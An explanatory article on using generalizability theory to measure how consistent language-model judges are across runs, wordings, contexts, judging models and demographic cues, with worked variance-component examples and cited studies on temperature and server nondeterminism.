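# Measuring the consistency of language model judgments with generalizability theory

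## Why one agreement figure cannot describe a model's consistency

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement. It comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies testing and measurement, where researchers have traditionally used it to study exam essays and the people who mark them. Researchers have begun applying it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because organisations now use these models to mark essays, sort job applications and grade other models' answers. A language model in that role is a *judging model*, and the thing it judges is a *case*.

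The usual evidence that a judging model is consistent is a single figure for how well its scores agree when someone sends the same request twice. This figure can be very high even when the scores depend heavily on factors irrelevant to the case.

### One loan application and four ways to move its score

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to act as a credit evaluator at a bank and rate a loan application with a single number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The applicant wants an unsecured loan of $10,000 over 36 months, has held a full-time job for three years, earns $50,000 a year and pays $500 a month on existing debts. The applicant also has a credit score of 680, $5,000 in savings and no late payments in five years. The average rating over all models and applicants was about 77.

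Suppose that one model returns 78. Four kinds of change, none of which touches the applicant's finances, could produce a different number.

- Someone sends the identical request again. Each repetition is a *run*. In *Thought Branches* (2025), a model decided 100 times per request whether to interview a job candidate, and for eight of the requests the answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no, with yes in 46% of runs on average.
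- Someone rewrites the instruction but keeps the criteria and the scale. Each version is a *wording*. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), an "expert" version of the instruction raised the average score that a small model gave to students' clinical reasoning, whereas a large model's averages hardly moved.
- The *context* changes, meaning the material or arrangement around the case. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, took a guest's request for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six identical runs. Next to three similar past cases marked as denied, it approved none of six; with the same three marked as approved, it approved all six. The researchers had picked requests that were close calls, so most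 refund requests would presumably move less.
- A *demographic cue* changes, that is, a detail such as a name or an explicit statement that signals the applicant's group. Chupilkin's instruction states the group outright. Changing "man" to "woman" raised the credit rating by 0.53 points on average, and changing "White" to "Black" raised it by 0.94.

The bank's choice of judging model is a further condition that could have been different, and studies of consistency usually vary it too.

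These sources of variation are easy to confuse. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) report in *Can AI Judge You?* that one model scored the same weakened résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and at 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Only the first surname belongs to a group with constitutional protection in India. They found no significant relation between surname group and score overall, and they singled out this pair after seeing the results. From these two scores alone, we cannot tell whether the name caused the 23-point gap, which would suggest discrimination, or whether a second run under the same name would have changed the score almost as much.

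### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model uses the whole text of the request to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation, without using a credit formula at any step.

A model about to write a score might assign probabilities of 50% to "78", 30% to "75" and 20% to "82". *Sampling* means picking at random in those proportions, so ten runs would give roughly five 78s, three 75s and two 82s. The *temperature* setting sharpens or flattens the proportions before the pick. At temperature 1 they stay as they are, at 0.5 the chance of a 78 rises to about 66%, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token. If the model writes out its reasoning before the score, it samples hundreds of tokens first, and one different word early on can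 lead to a different argument.

Temperature therefore has a large influence on how consistent a model looks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found the same verdict in more than 95% of repetitions at temperature 0, but in as few as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 models scored essays at a temperature of 0.7, and that setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation from run to run, depending on the model. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that some variation can remain at temperature 0, for technical reasons explained later.

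A low temperature also does not reduce the model's uncertainty about its answer. Messing (2026) observes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that taking the most likely token hides the spread of probabilities without removing it. In the loan example, the bank would see 78 every time, even though half of the probability was on other scores.

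Running a model again on the same prompt draws another answer from the same set of probabilities. Changing the wording, the context or a name changes the input, and so changes the probabilities themselves. Repeated runs of the original prompt therefore cannot show what the probabilities would be for a changed prompt, no matter how many runs there are.

### Variance, and the true score of classical test theory

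A small table makes this concrete. The scores are invented. Three applicants each receive three runs under wording A and three under wording B.

| Applicant | Wording A, three runs | Mean | Wording B, three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81, 83, 82 | 82 | 74, 73, 75 | 74 |
| Q | 76, 75, 77 | 76 | 80, 81, 79 | 80 |
| R | 71, 70, 69 | 70 | 67, 68, 69 | 68 |

*Variance* is the standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the count. For applicant P under wording A, the differences are −1, 1 and 0, so the squares add up to 2 and the variance is 1. The variance between runs is also 1 for every other applicant and wording. The three applicants' means under wording A (82, 76 and 70) have a variance of 36. Differences between applicants are therefore far larger than differences between runs, as a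 lender would hope.

Classical test theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's work in 1904, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the test, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. In the 1992 teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan describes this error as "single" and "undifferentiated", meaning that everything that makes one repetition differ from another goes into one term.

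Applicant P's true score depends on what counts as a repetition of the test. If the repetitions are runs of wording A, the true score is about 82. If they are runs of wording B, it is about 74. If the bank regards the two wordings as interchangeable, it is about 78, and the difference between the wordings becomes error. The choice of repetition therefore determines whether the wording's effect counts as part of the true score or as error, and a model with one error term cannot represent that choice.

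### What the common agreement figures report

Studies of judging models mostly use one of four statistics.

*Percent agreement* is the share of comparisons in which two scores are the same. It depends a great deal on what counts as the same. Under wording A in the table, no applicant receives the same number twice, so agreement on exact scores is zero. But if the bank lends at 78 and above, agreement on the decision is 100%. The figure also depends on whether runs are compared two at a time or all together. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded the exams of 435 students four times. A student's total out of 40 was identical in 67.5% of pairs of runs, but only 49% of students got the same total in all four runs.

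*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. If a model rejects 90% of applicants, two statistically independent runs would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint rejections plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint acceptances). Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so an observed agreement of 91% would give (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Weighted kappa also penalises disagreements by their distance on the scale, which the unweighted version ignores.

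*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing data and with most kinds of scale, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. The runs under wording A have an alpha of 0.96.

The *intraclass correlation* is roughly the proportion of the variance that lies between cases rather than between different scores of the same case. It has several forms, which give 0.96 or 0.97 for wording A. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, kappa with squared distances as weights estimates the intraclass correlation.

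All four can compare runs, wordings, or judging models. But Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that each handles only one of these at a time, and that none divides the error among several sources.

### Agreement between runs covers only the instruction that was run

Wording B also reaches an alpha of 0.96, so both instructions are excellent by the usual standard. Yet a bank that lends to applicants scoring 78 or above would lend only to P under wording A and only to Q under wording B, and the correlation between the applicants' means under the two wordings is 0.5. Wording A affects P's score in the same way in every run. A comparison between runs therefore counts that effect as a real difference between applicants, which raises the agreement figure.

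Averaging more runs of wording A would not bring P's mean closer to 74. A thousand runs would give a precise mean that is still near 82. *LLM Judges as Raters* similarly notes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate" when a judging model is too harsh or too lenient.

Kishore works through the same problem on a larger scale, with simulated scores for 120 written requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models score each request five times under each of four wordings. For each of the twelve combinations of model and wording, alpha between runs ranges from 0.91 to 0.94. The corresponding reliability of a single score is 0.74 once differences between wordings and between models count as error. Because Kishore chose the amounts of variation in advance, the example shows that the gap can arise but is little evidence of how large it usually is.

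*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports a similar gap in real data. GPT-5.2 answered the same healthcare questions five times at temperature 1. The share of affirmative answers varied little between runs, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of at most 0.013. But the share ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 across eight ways of signalling who was asking, a range far too wide to be noise between runs. Each share is an average over many questions, so changes in single answers cancel out, and individual verdicts are less stable than the standard deviation suggests.

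A single agreement figure can also hide the effect of the choice of judging model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an intraclass correlation of 0.977 over three runs at temperature 0, while alpha between the study's two judging models was 0.627. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the difference in formula is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Messing examined the consequences for published results. In two applications, on safety ratings and political ideology, the conventional standard error (the usual statement of uncertainty about an average) was 53% to 70% smaller than one that also accounted for variation in wording and judging model.

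### The origin of generalizability theory and the question it answers

Researchers in educational testing faced this problem long before language models existed. An essay mark depends on the question, the marker and the day, and two markers who agree about one essay question may rank the same students differently on the next. In a 1963 paper, Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed a "liberalization" of reliability theory. They replaced the single error term with several, which they estimated using methods from analysis of variance, a technique that divides the variation in experimental results among its causes. Cronbach, Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the full treatment in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In his module, Brennan calls that book the most authoritative work on the subject and generally too difficult for beginners. Brennan's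 2001 book, which has the same title as the module, has become a standard reference, and both Kishore and Messing build on it.

Researchers have only recently applied generalizability theory to language models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares human and model raters on an American school exam in Chinese and treats the rater and the task as separate sources of error.

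The theory is concerned with how far a score obtained under some conditions holds under others that its user would have accepted just as readily, rather than simply with how reliable the score is. A *condition* is one circumstance of measurement, such as wording A. A *facet* is a set of conditions of the same kind, such as wording, run, context or judging model. The *universe of admissible conditions*, which Brennan and Kishore call the "universe of admissible observations", contains every condition that the user would accept as equally good.

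The user has to decide what that universe includes, since no calculation can. Brennan gives the example of one investigator who would accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a marker, and another who wants high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but a reliability figure one calculates may be of little interest to the other. There are limits to what can belong to the same universe. Kishore considers a paraphrase that adds a criterion to be a different instrument rather than another wording of the old one.

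If a bank uses only wording A and wants to know how stable its own system is, agreement between runs is the right figure, provided the context and the judging model are also held constant. But that figure supports only a claim about those fixed conditions. Brennan points out that an investigator who treats the essay questions as fixed cannot draw any inference about different questions, and the same holds for instructions. If the bank tells applicant Q that the refusal reflects Q's creditworthiness, it is claiming more than that wording A produced a 76. To support that claim, it needs scores under other acceptable wordings, which it cannot get from stored runs of wording A, however many it has.

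## How the variance is split and turned into a reliability figure

A generalizability analysis has two steps. In a *G-study* (generalizability study), the investigator collects scores under deliberately varied conditions and estimates the *variance components*, which are the amounts of score variance that come from each source. A *D-study* (decision study) uses these components to predict, without new data, how reliable scores would be under another arrangement, such as two wordings and three judging models instead of one of each. Before either step, the investigator has to decide what the scores are meant to tell apart.

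### The object of measurement

The *object of measurement* is what the scores should tell apart, which for a bank is the applicants. An applicant's *universe score* is the average score they would receive over all admissible conditions, and it corresponds to the true score in classical test theory. The variance of universe scores is the signal, and any other variation in the scores is error.

In educational testing, the object is usually the person who takes the test, but any part of a design can serve as the object. *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes this "principle of symmetry", which Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal proposed in the 1970s. When students rate their teachers, for example, the object is the classroom, and differences between students count as error, although they would be the signal in an exam.

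The choice of what counts as signal and what counts as error can change the result a great deal. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed tests of AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. A company choosing an agent to buy is comparing combinations of model and scaffold, so if one model works unusually well with one scaffold, that effect counts as signal. A researcher ranking the underlying models needs an order that holds whatever the scaffold, so the same effect counts as error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the ranking was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the combinations, depending on the benchmark, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models.

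Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured a more complicated object: each model's profile, or pattern of preferences across 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Hung asked eight models how they regarded these outcomes, using five prompt formats. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished the models' profiles held across formats, and the other 87.6% depended on the format. The reliability of a profile was 0.348.

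Messing is interested in the average score over a whole benchmark rather than in ranking its items. The variance between items, which would be signal for a bank, is therefore error in that average, because another sample of items would have given a different one.

An auditor checking the bank for discrimination wants to measure the gap between groups. Suppose the auditor submits each application twice, once with "man" and once with "woman", and subtracts one score from the other. The finances are identical in both versions, so the differences between applicants cancel out. The result combines the average effect of the cue, any variation in that effect between applications, and the noise in both requests. In the previous section's invented loan table, the variance between runs was 1, so the difference between two single runs would have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4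 points. That is more than twice the average gap of 0.53 points that Chupilkin found between men and women. A model can thus rank applicants very reliably while a single pair of scores gives almost no information about the gap. If the auditor compares different men with different women, the differences between applicants add further noise.

### Crossed and nested designs

A *level* of a facet is a single instance of it, such as one wording or one judging model. Two facets are *crossed* if every level of one appears with every level of the other. If three judging models score every case under each of four wordings, cases, wordings and models are all crossed. Each combination of a case, a wording and a model is a *cell*.

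Runs, however, are *nested* within cells, because the third run in one cell shares only its number with the third run in another.

An investigator can also nest other facets to save money, such as by giving one model only wording A and another only wording B. But a difference between the two sets of scores could then come from either the wording or the model. Brennan therefore recommends a fully crossed G-study where possible. Investigators can then use its variance components to predict the reliability of later designs, whether crossed or nested.

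Different designs can produce data with the same layout. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a supplement to a Council of Europe manual on language exams, imagines a contest in which young musicians play several pieces for a jury. The musicians could play each piece once for the whole jury or separately for each juror. Either way, the marks would fit the same table of musicians, pieces and jurors. But when all the jurors hear the same performance, a slip lowers all their marks, and we can't tell from their agreement whether the musician usually plays the piece badly. The same problem arises when several models score an answer that another model generated only once.

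### Main effects, interactions and the full model

A *main effect* is a shift that applies to all cases alike. An *interaction* is an effect that differs from case to case. The loan table contains both. These are the mean scores over three runs:

| Applicant | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| Q | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| R | 70 | 68 | 69 |
| Average | 76 | 74 | 75 |

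Scores under wording A average one point above the overall average of 75, so its main effect is +1. If there were only main effects, applicant P would score 79 under wording A, which is P's average of 78 plus 1. P's actual mean is 82, so the interaction between P and wording A is +3. Q would also score 79 but actually scored 76, so its interaction is −3. R's interaction is zero. The main effects of the wordings are small, and the change in order between P and Q comes entirely from the interaction.

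With judging models as a further facet, each score is a sum of nine terms. Write *c* for the case, *w* for the wording, *m* for the judging model and *r* for the run:

X = μ + c + w + m + cw + cm + wm + cwm + r

Here μ is the overall average, single letters are main effects, combined letters are interactions, and *r* is the deviation of one run from the average of its cell. The theory assumes the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of a single score.

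In Kishore's simulation, described earlier, three models each score 120 requests under four wordings, with five runs per cell. Kishore generated the 7,200 scores from the equation above, then rounded them and cut them off at the ends of a scale from 0 to 5. Because the data are simulated, the estimates don't describe any real model, but they are useful for illustrating the calculation.

| Component | What it measures | Estimate (simulated data) |
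|---|---|---|
| σ²(c) | Differences between cases, the signal | 1.089 |
| σ²(w) | Some wordings are harsher than others | 0.053 |
| σ²(m) | Some models are harsher than others | 0.077 |
| σ²(cw) | Wordings put the cases in different orders | 0.052 |
| σ²(cm) | Models put the cases in different orders | 0.154 |
| σ²(wm) | A wording makes some models harsher than others | 0.009 |
| σ²(cwm) | Particular pairings of wording and model reorder the cases further | 0.072 |
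| σ²(r) | Variation from run to run, with any other unexplained error | 0.108 |

The total variance is 1.614, of which 67.5% is signal. Disagreement between models about which requests are better is the largest source of error, about one and a half times as large as the variation between runs.

### Estimating the components

The oldest method of estimation is analysis of variance. For each source, the investigator calculates a *mean square*, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. The average value expected for each mean square depends on the variance components. Setting the observed mean squares equal to their expected values gives a few simple equations. For the loan table, with three applicants, two wordings and three runs per cell, the equations are:

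| Source | Mean square | Predicted value | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 162 | σ²(r) + 3σ²(cw) + 6σ²(c) | (162 − 54) / 6 = 18 |
| Wordings | 18 | σ²(r) + 3σ²(cw) + 9σ²(w) | (18 − 54) / 9 = −4 |
| Applicant × wording | 54 | σ²(r) + 3σ²(cw) | (54 − 1) / 3 = 17.7 |
| Runs | 1 | σ²(r) | 1 |

The subtraction is necessary because averages over a few conditions still contain some error. The applicants' averages (78, 78 and 69) have a variance of 27, but a third of that comes from the interaction and the runs, which leaves 18 for differences between the applicants themselves. The interaction variance is almost as large, so in this example changing the wording shifts the applicants relative to one another nearly as much as they differ overall.

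The estimated variance for wordings is negative, although a true variance cannot be. This happens when the true variance is close to zero or the sample is small, and two wordings are a very small sample. The usual remedy is to replace the negative estimate with zero, as the open-source program in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) does automatically. Shavelson and Webb call this reasonable but point out that it biases the estimates.

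With only one run per cell, the last row of the table would be missing. If an applicant got an unusual score under wording B, no calculation could then separate a lasting interaction from chance variation in that run. Stanford AIMS Lab gives this as the statistical reason for repeating trials.

Analysis of variance also works best on tables with no missing scores. Hung left three of the eight models, including Claude, out of the main analysis because they returned too few usable answers and the method required equal numbers of scores throughout.

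A *mixed model* handles missing scores better. The investigator enters each facet and interaction as a random effect, and software finds the variances that would make the observed scores most probable. The standard version, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), also accounts for the overall average being an estimate. Kishore used the lme4 package for the statistical language R, and analysis of variance gave the same components to three decimal places. After Kishore deleted 3% of the scores at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

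Hardy and colleagues had much larger gaps, since most combinations of model and scaffold were missing from their data. They used Bayesian estimation, which combines the scores with prior assumptions about how large each variance is likely to be. This method cannot produce negative variances, and it gives a range of plausible values for each component. Generalizability coefficients calculated from those values also have a range, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports them that way.

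Whatever the method, a study with few levels of a facet gives a poor estimate of that facet's variance. Kishore estimates the variance from differences in harshness between the three models at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for variation between runs, which is based on thousands of scores, is only 0.104 to 0.112. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. In one set of simulations they review, stable estimates of a facet's main effect needed at least eight levels.

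### Relative error, absolute error and the two coefficients

A D-study uses the fact that the average of *n* independent values has 1/*n* of the variance of a single value. Suppose a bank plans to average each applicant's scores over n_w wordings, n_m judging models and n_r runs per cell. The variance from the interaction between case and wording is divided by n_w, because the average contains n_w different draws of that interaction. More runs do not reduce this variance, since every run of a wording contains the same draw. The variance between runs is divided by n_w × n_m × n_r, the total number of scores per applicant.

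*Absolute error* is the difference between an applicant's average score and universe score. Every term in the model except μ and *c* contributes to it. *Relative error* concerns only the applicant's position among the others, measured as the distance from the average of all applicants. If every applicant goes through the same wordings and models, a harsh wording lowers all the scores equally and leaves those distances unchanged. The terms *w*, *m* and *wm* therefore cancel, and the relative error variance is

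σ²(δ) = σ²(cw)/n_w + σ²(cm)/n_m + σ²(cwm)/(n_w n_m) + σ²(r)/(n_w n_m n_r)

The absolute error variance adds the shifts in harshness:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(w)/n_w + σ²(m)/n_m + σ²(wm)/(n_w n_m)

Each kind of error has its own reliability figure, the share of signal in signal plus error:

Eρ² = σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(Δ)]

The *generalizability coefficient*, Eρ², is the right figure when only the order of the cases matters, for example when an employer interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants. The *dependability coefficient*, Φ (phi), applies when the level of the score matters, as with a pass mark or a comparison with scores from another study. If a new judging model gives everyone five points less, the same ten people get interviews, but fewer people reach a pass mark of 78. Φ is never higher than Eρ² because it counts every source of error that Eρ² counts, and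 usually more.

Differences in harshness cancel out only when all cases share the same conditions, as Hardy and colleagues point out. If a bank sends half its applications to a strict model and half to a lenient one, the difference in harshness changes the ranking. When each case has its own set of conditions, relative and absolute error are equal.

Eρ² is also approximately the correlation to expect between two sets of scores for the same cases, each obtained under a fresh draw of conditions. For a single run of a single wording in the loan table, it is 18 / (18 + 17.7 + 1), or 0.49, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.5 between the applicants' means under the two wordings.

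### From an alpha of 0.93 to a coefficient of 0.74

In Kishore's simulation, a single score comes from one wording, one model and one run, so no variance component is divided. The relative error variance is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and Eρ² is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Adding the shifts in harshness brings the absolute error variance to 0.525, which gives a Φ of 0.67. The square root of 0.525 is about 0.72, so a single score typically differs from the universe score by roughly 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

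Krippendorff's alpha between runs had a median of 0.93 in the same data. It counts all three interactions with the case as signal because they recur in every run. The signal is 1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 = 1.367, and 1.367 / (1.367 + 0.108) is 0.93. Both calculations have the same denominator, 1.475, so the whole drop from 0.93 to 0.74 comes from counting 0.278 of variance as error instead of signal.

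Kishore then applies the formulas to other designs:

| Wordings | Judging models | Runs | Requests per case | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

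Five runs of one configuration give a reliability of only 0.78, because they reduce the run component from 0.108 to about 0.022 but leave the other 0.278 of error unchanged. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise reliability only to 0.80. Using two wordings with two models takes four requests instead of five and gives a reliability of 0.88. This design halves the variance from both two-way interactions with the case and divides the remaining error by four, so the relative error variance is 0.026 + 0.077 + 0.018 + 0.027 = 0.148.

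The Spearman–Brown formula, which classical test theory uses to predict the effect of lengthening a test, fails here because it has only one error term and divides all of it by the number of runs. Starting from 0.74, it predicts a reliability of 0.93 for five runs. Brennan demonstrates the same failure with an exam. Spearman–Brown predicts that doubling the number of essay questions will raise the reliability from 0.74 to 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82, because extra questions don't reduce disagreement between markers.

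The advice to add models and wordings rather than runs follows from the variances Kishore chose. If the run component were large and the interactions small, the same formulas would favour more runs. But real studies show the same kind of ceiling. In Hardy and colleagues' data, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because the number of scaffolds limited it. Hung calculated that a model's preference profile would need about 38 prompt formats, rather than five, to reach a coefficient of 0.80.

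### Fixed and random facets

All the coefficients in the table treat wordings and models as *random* facets, meaning that the levels in the study represent a wider set of possible levels. A facet is *fixed* if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest. An investigator repeating the study would choose new levels of a random facet but keep the same levels of a fixed one.

Suppose a language school always uses the same three models and wants to know only how stable that panel's scores are. A request's universe score is then its average over those three models, including any tendency they have to score particular requests higher or lower than other models would. The variance from the interaction between request and model, divided by the number of models, therefore counts as signal rather than error. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, explain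 the rule with 419 school essays that two raters marked on eight scales, such as spelling and organisation. If the final mark is defined as the average over those eight scales, a pupil's particular strength in spelling is part of the ability being measured, not error.

For Kishore's design with four wordings, three models and one run, the interaction contributes 0.154 / 3, or 0.051. Adding it to the signal gives 1.140, and the remaining relative error variance is 0.028. Eρ² rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Φ rises from 0.90 to 0.96, since differences in harshness between the models no longer count as error either. The scores have not changed, and the higher figures support only the claim that this panel would rate the requests in much the same way again, not any claim about how another capable model would rate them.

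At least one facet has to be random. If every facet were fixed, all error would be zero by definition, and as Brennan remarks, "No measurement procedure is that precise!" In a comparison between runs of one configuration, the run is the random facet, and the wording and the model are each fixed at a single level.

Researchers decide which factors to treat as fixed or random based on what they want to claim. Messing treats items and wordings as random but judging models as fixed, because people usually choose a judging model on purpose and do not want to generalise to a population of models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* treats task types as fixed and individual tasks and raters as random, because every form of the exam contains the same two types of task with new questions.

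Strict random sampling is rare in practice. Shavelson and Webb suggest a weaker test, *exchangeability*, under which a facet can count as random if the investigator could swap the observed levels for unobserved ones without changing the meaning of the study. Researchers disagree about whether wordings and language models pass that test.

Fixing a facet can also hide a disagreement that users should know about. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study that averaged teachers' behaviour over reading and mathematics lessons, although teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects. Shavelson and Webb recommend reporting results for each level of a fixed facet as well as the average. For a panel of judging models, that would mean publishing each model's scores alongside the panel's.

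### A bias that raises the reliability figure

Kishore also added a length bias to the simulated data. The models gave longer requests higher scores than their quality deserved, but the human raters did not. Because the bias was the same under every wording, model and run, it became part of each request's universe score, and its variance went into σ²(c), the signal.

Neither the reliability figures nor a comparison with three simulated human raters revealed it. The average score over four wordings and three models had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score and a weighted kappa of 0.72 with individual raters, both above the usual minimum of 0.70. The models' and raters' mean scores were almost identical, but only because Kishore had added 0.20 to the models' scores to make them match.

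Kishore found the bias by subtracting the average human score from the average model score and comparing the difference with length. For every additional 9.5 words (one standard deviation), the models' average rose by 0.23 points relative to the human average. Length correlated at 0.56 with the models' scores and at 0.38 with the human scores.

The length bias also made the models look more reliable. Their signal variance was 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the human raters, and part of the difference came from length. With a signal variance of 0.871 and the same error, the coefficient for a single score would have been 0.69 instead of 0.74. A larger panel would not remove the bias, because averaging removes only effects that differ between wordings, models or runs. Kishore suggests telling the models to disregard length, calibrating their scores against a sample that people have rated, or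 controlling for length in later analyses, and then repeating the whole G-study.

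## Repeated requests and changes in the served model

The D-study formulas treat *runs*, the repetitions of an identical request, as independent draws from one fixed set of probabilities. A repeated request can return a different verdict because the software picked another token at random, because the server's arithmetic came out slightly differently, or because the provider changed the model in the meantime. Random picking fits the formulas well. The arithmetic depends on how busy the server is, which can affect many requests at once, so those runs may not be independent. A changed model has a different set of probabilities, so runs from before and after the change don't share one fixed set.

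### Sampling at a temperature above zero

A language model's calculation ends with a number called a *logit* for every possible next token. Software divides the logits by the temperature and converts them into probabilities. Compared with temperature 1, this raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the invented loan model that answers 75, 78 or 82, the effect is as follows:

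| Temperature | Chance of 75 | Chance of 78 | Chance of 82 | Average score | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 77.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 66% | 11% | 77.7 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78 | 0 |

The choice of temperature therefore determines much of the run variance but barely changes the average. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows the same pattern in real scores. A judging model rated 30 answers five times at each temperature for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the average ratings and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. Those levels were far apart, so noise was unlikely to reorder them.

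In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli found that language models' essay marks can be very repeatable even with sampling. The study used 12 models from four providers to score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Each model scored each essay at least three times at temperature 0.7, except one, which became unavailable before the English essays were scored. On the Portuguese essays, nine models needed one run to reach a dependability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. At temperature 0, the cheaper models reached 0.90 to 1.00 with one run.

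This dependability coefficient is narrower than the Φ of the previous section because it counts only variation between runs as error. It shows that a model would give an essay much the same mark again, but not that another model would. Temperature caused much of the variance between runs but hardly affected how harshly the models marked. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 changed each model's average mark by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

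Researchers do not always know which temperature they used. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined software that Japan's AI Safety Institute published for testing model safety. The software has a judging model return a pass or fail but does not specify a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. In 20 identical runs, up to about half of the verdicts on a borderline item disagreed with the rest. A single run would not have revealed this disagreement. Researchers also cannot always set the temperature to 0, because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer the setting.

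Comparisons between two answers can be noisier than the essay results suggest. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small, now old models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. Each model judged each of 29 pairs 50 times. The *flip rate* is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. At temperature 1, it averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Few pairs were close to these averages. The median flip rates were 4% and 6%, but for each model eight pairs had a rate above 20%. At temperature 0, with ten runs per pair, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

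These flip rates probably overstate the variation between identical requests, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. A model that always preferred whichever answer came first would flip about half the time, even if it never changed its verdict for a given order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested the two effects separately. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed none of the verdicts of four small models, whereas swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to the provider's servers, but the shuffling could explain some or even most of them.

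### Differences that remain at temperature zero

At temperature 0, identical logits always give identical text, but the logits can vary. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

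A commercial server processes requests from many customers together, in a *batch*. The size of the batch changes how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. An identical request can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how many other requests are in its batch. Usually this has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

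In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own computer with two small models and several clinical prompts. When the computer handled one request at a time, each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and setting gave 20 identical answers at temperature 0. When they repeated the test with other requests in progress, 4 of the 12 gave answers that differed.

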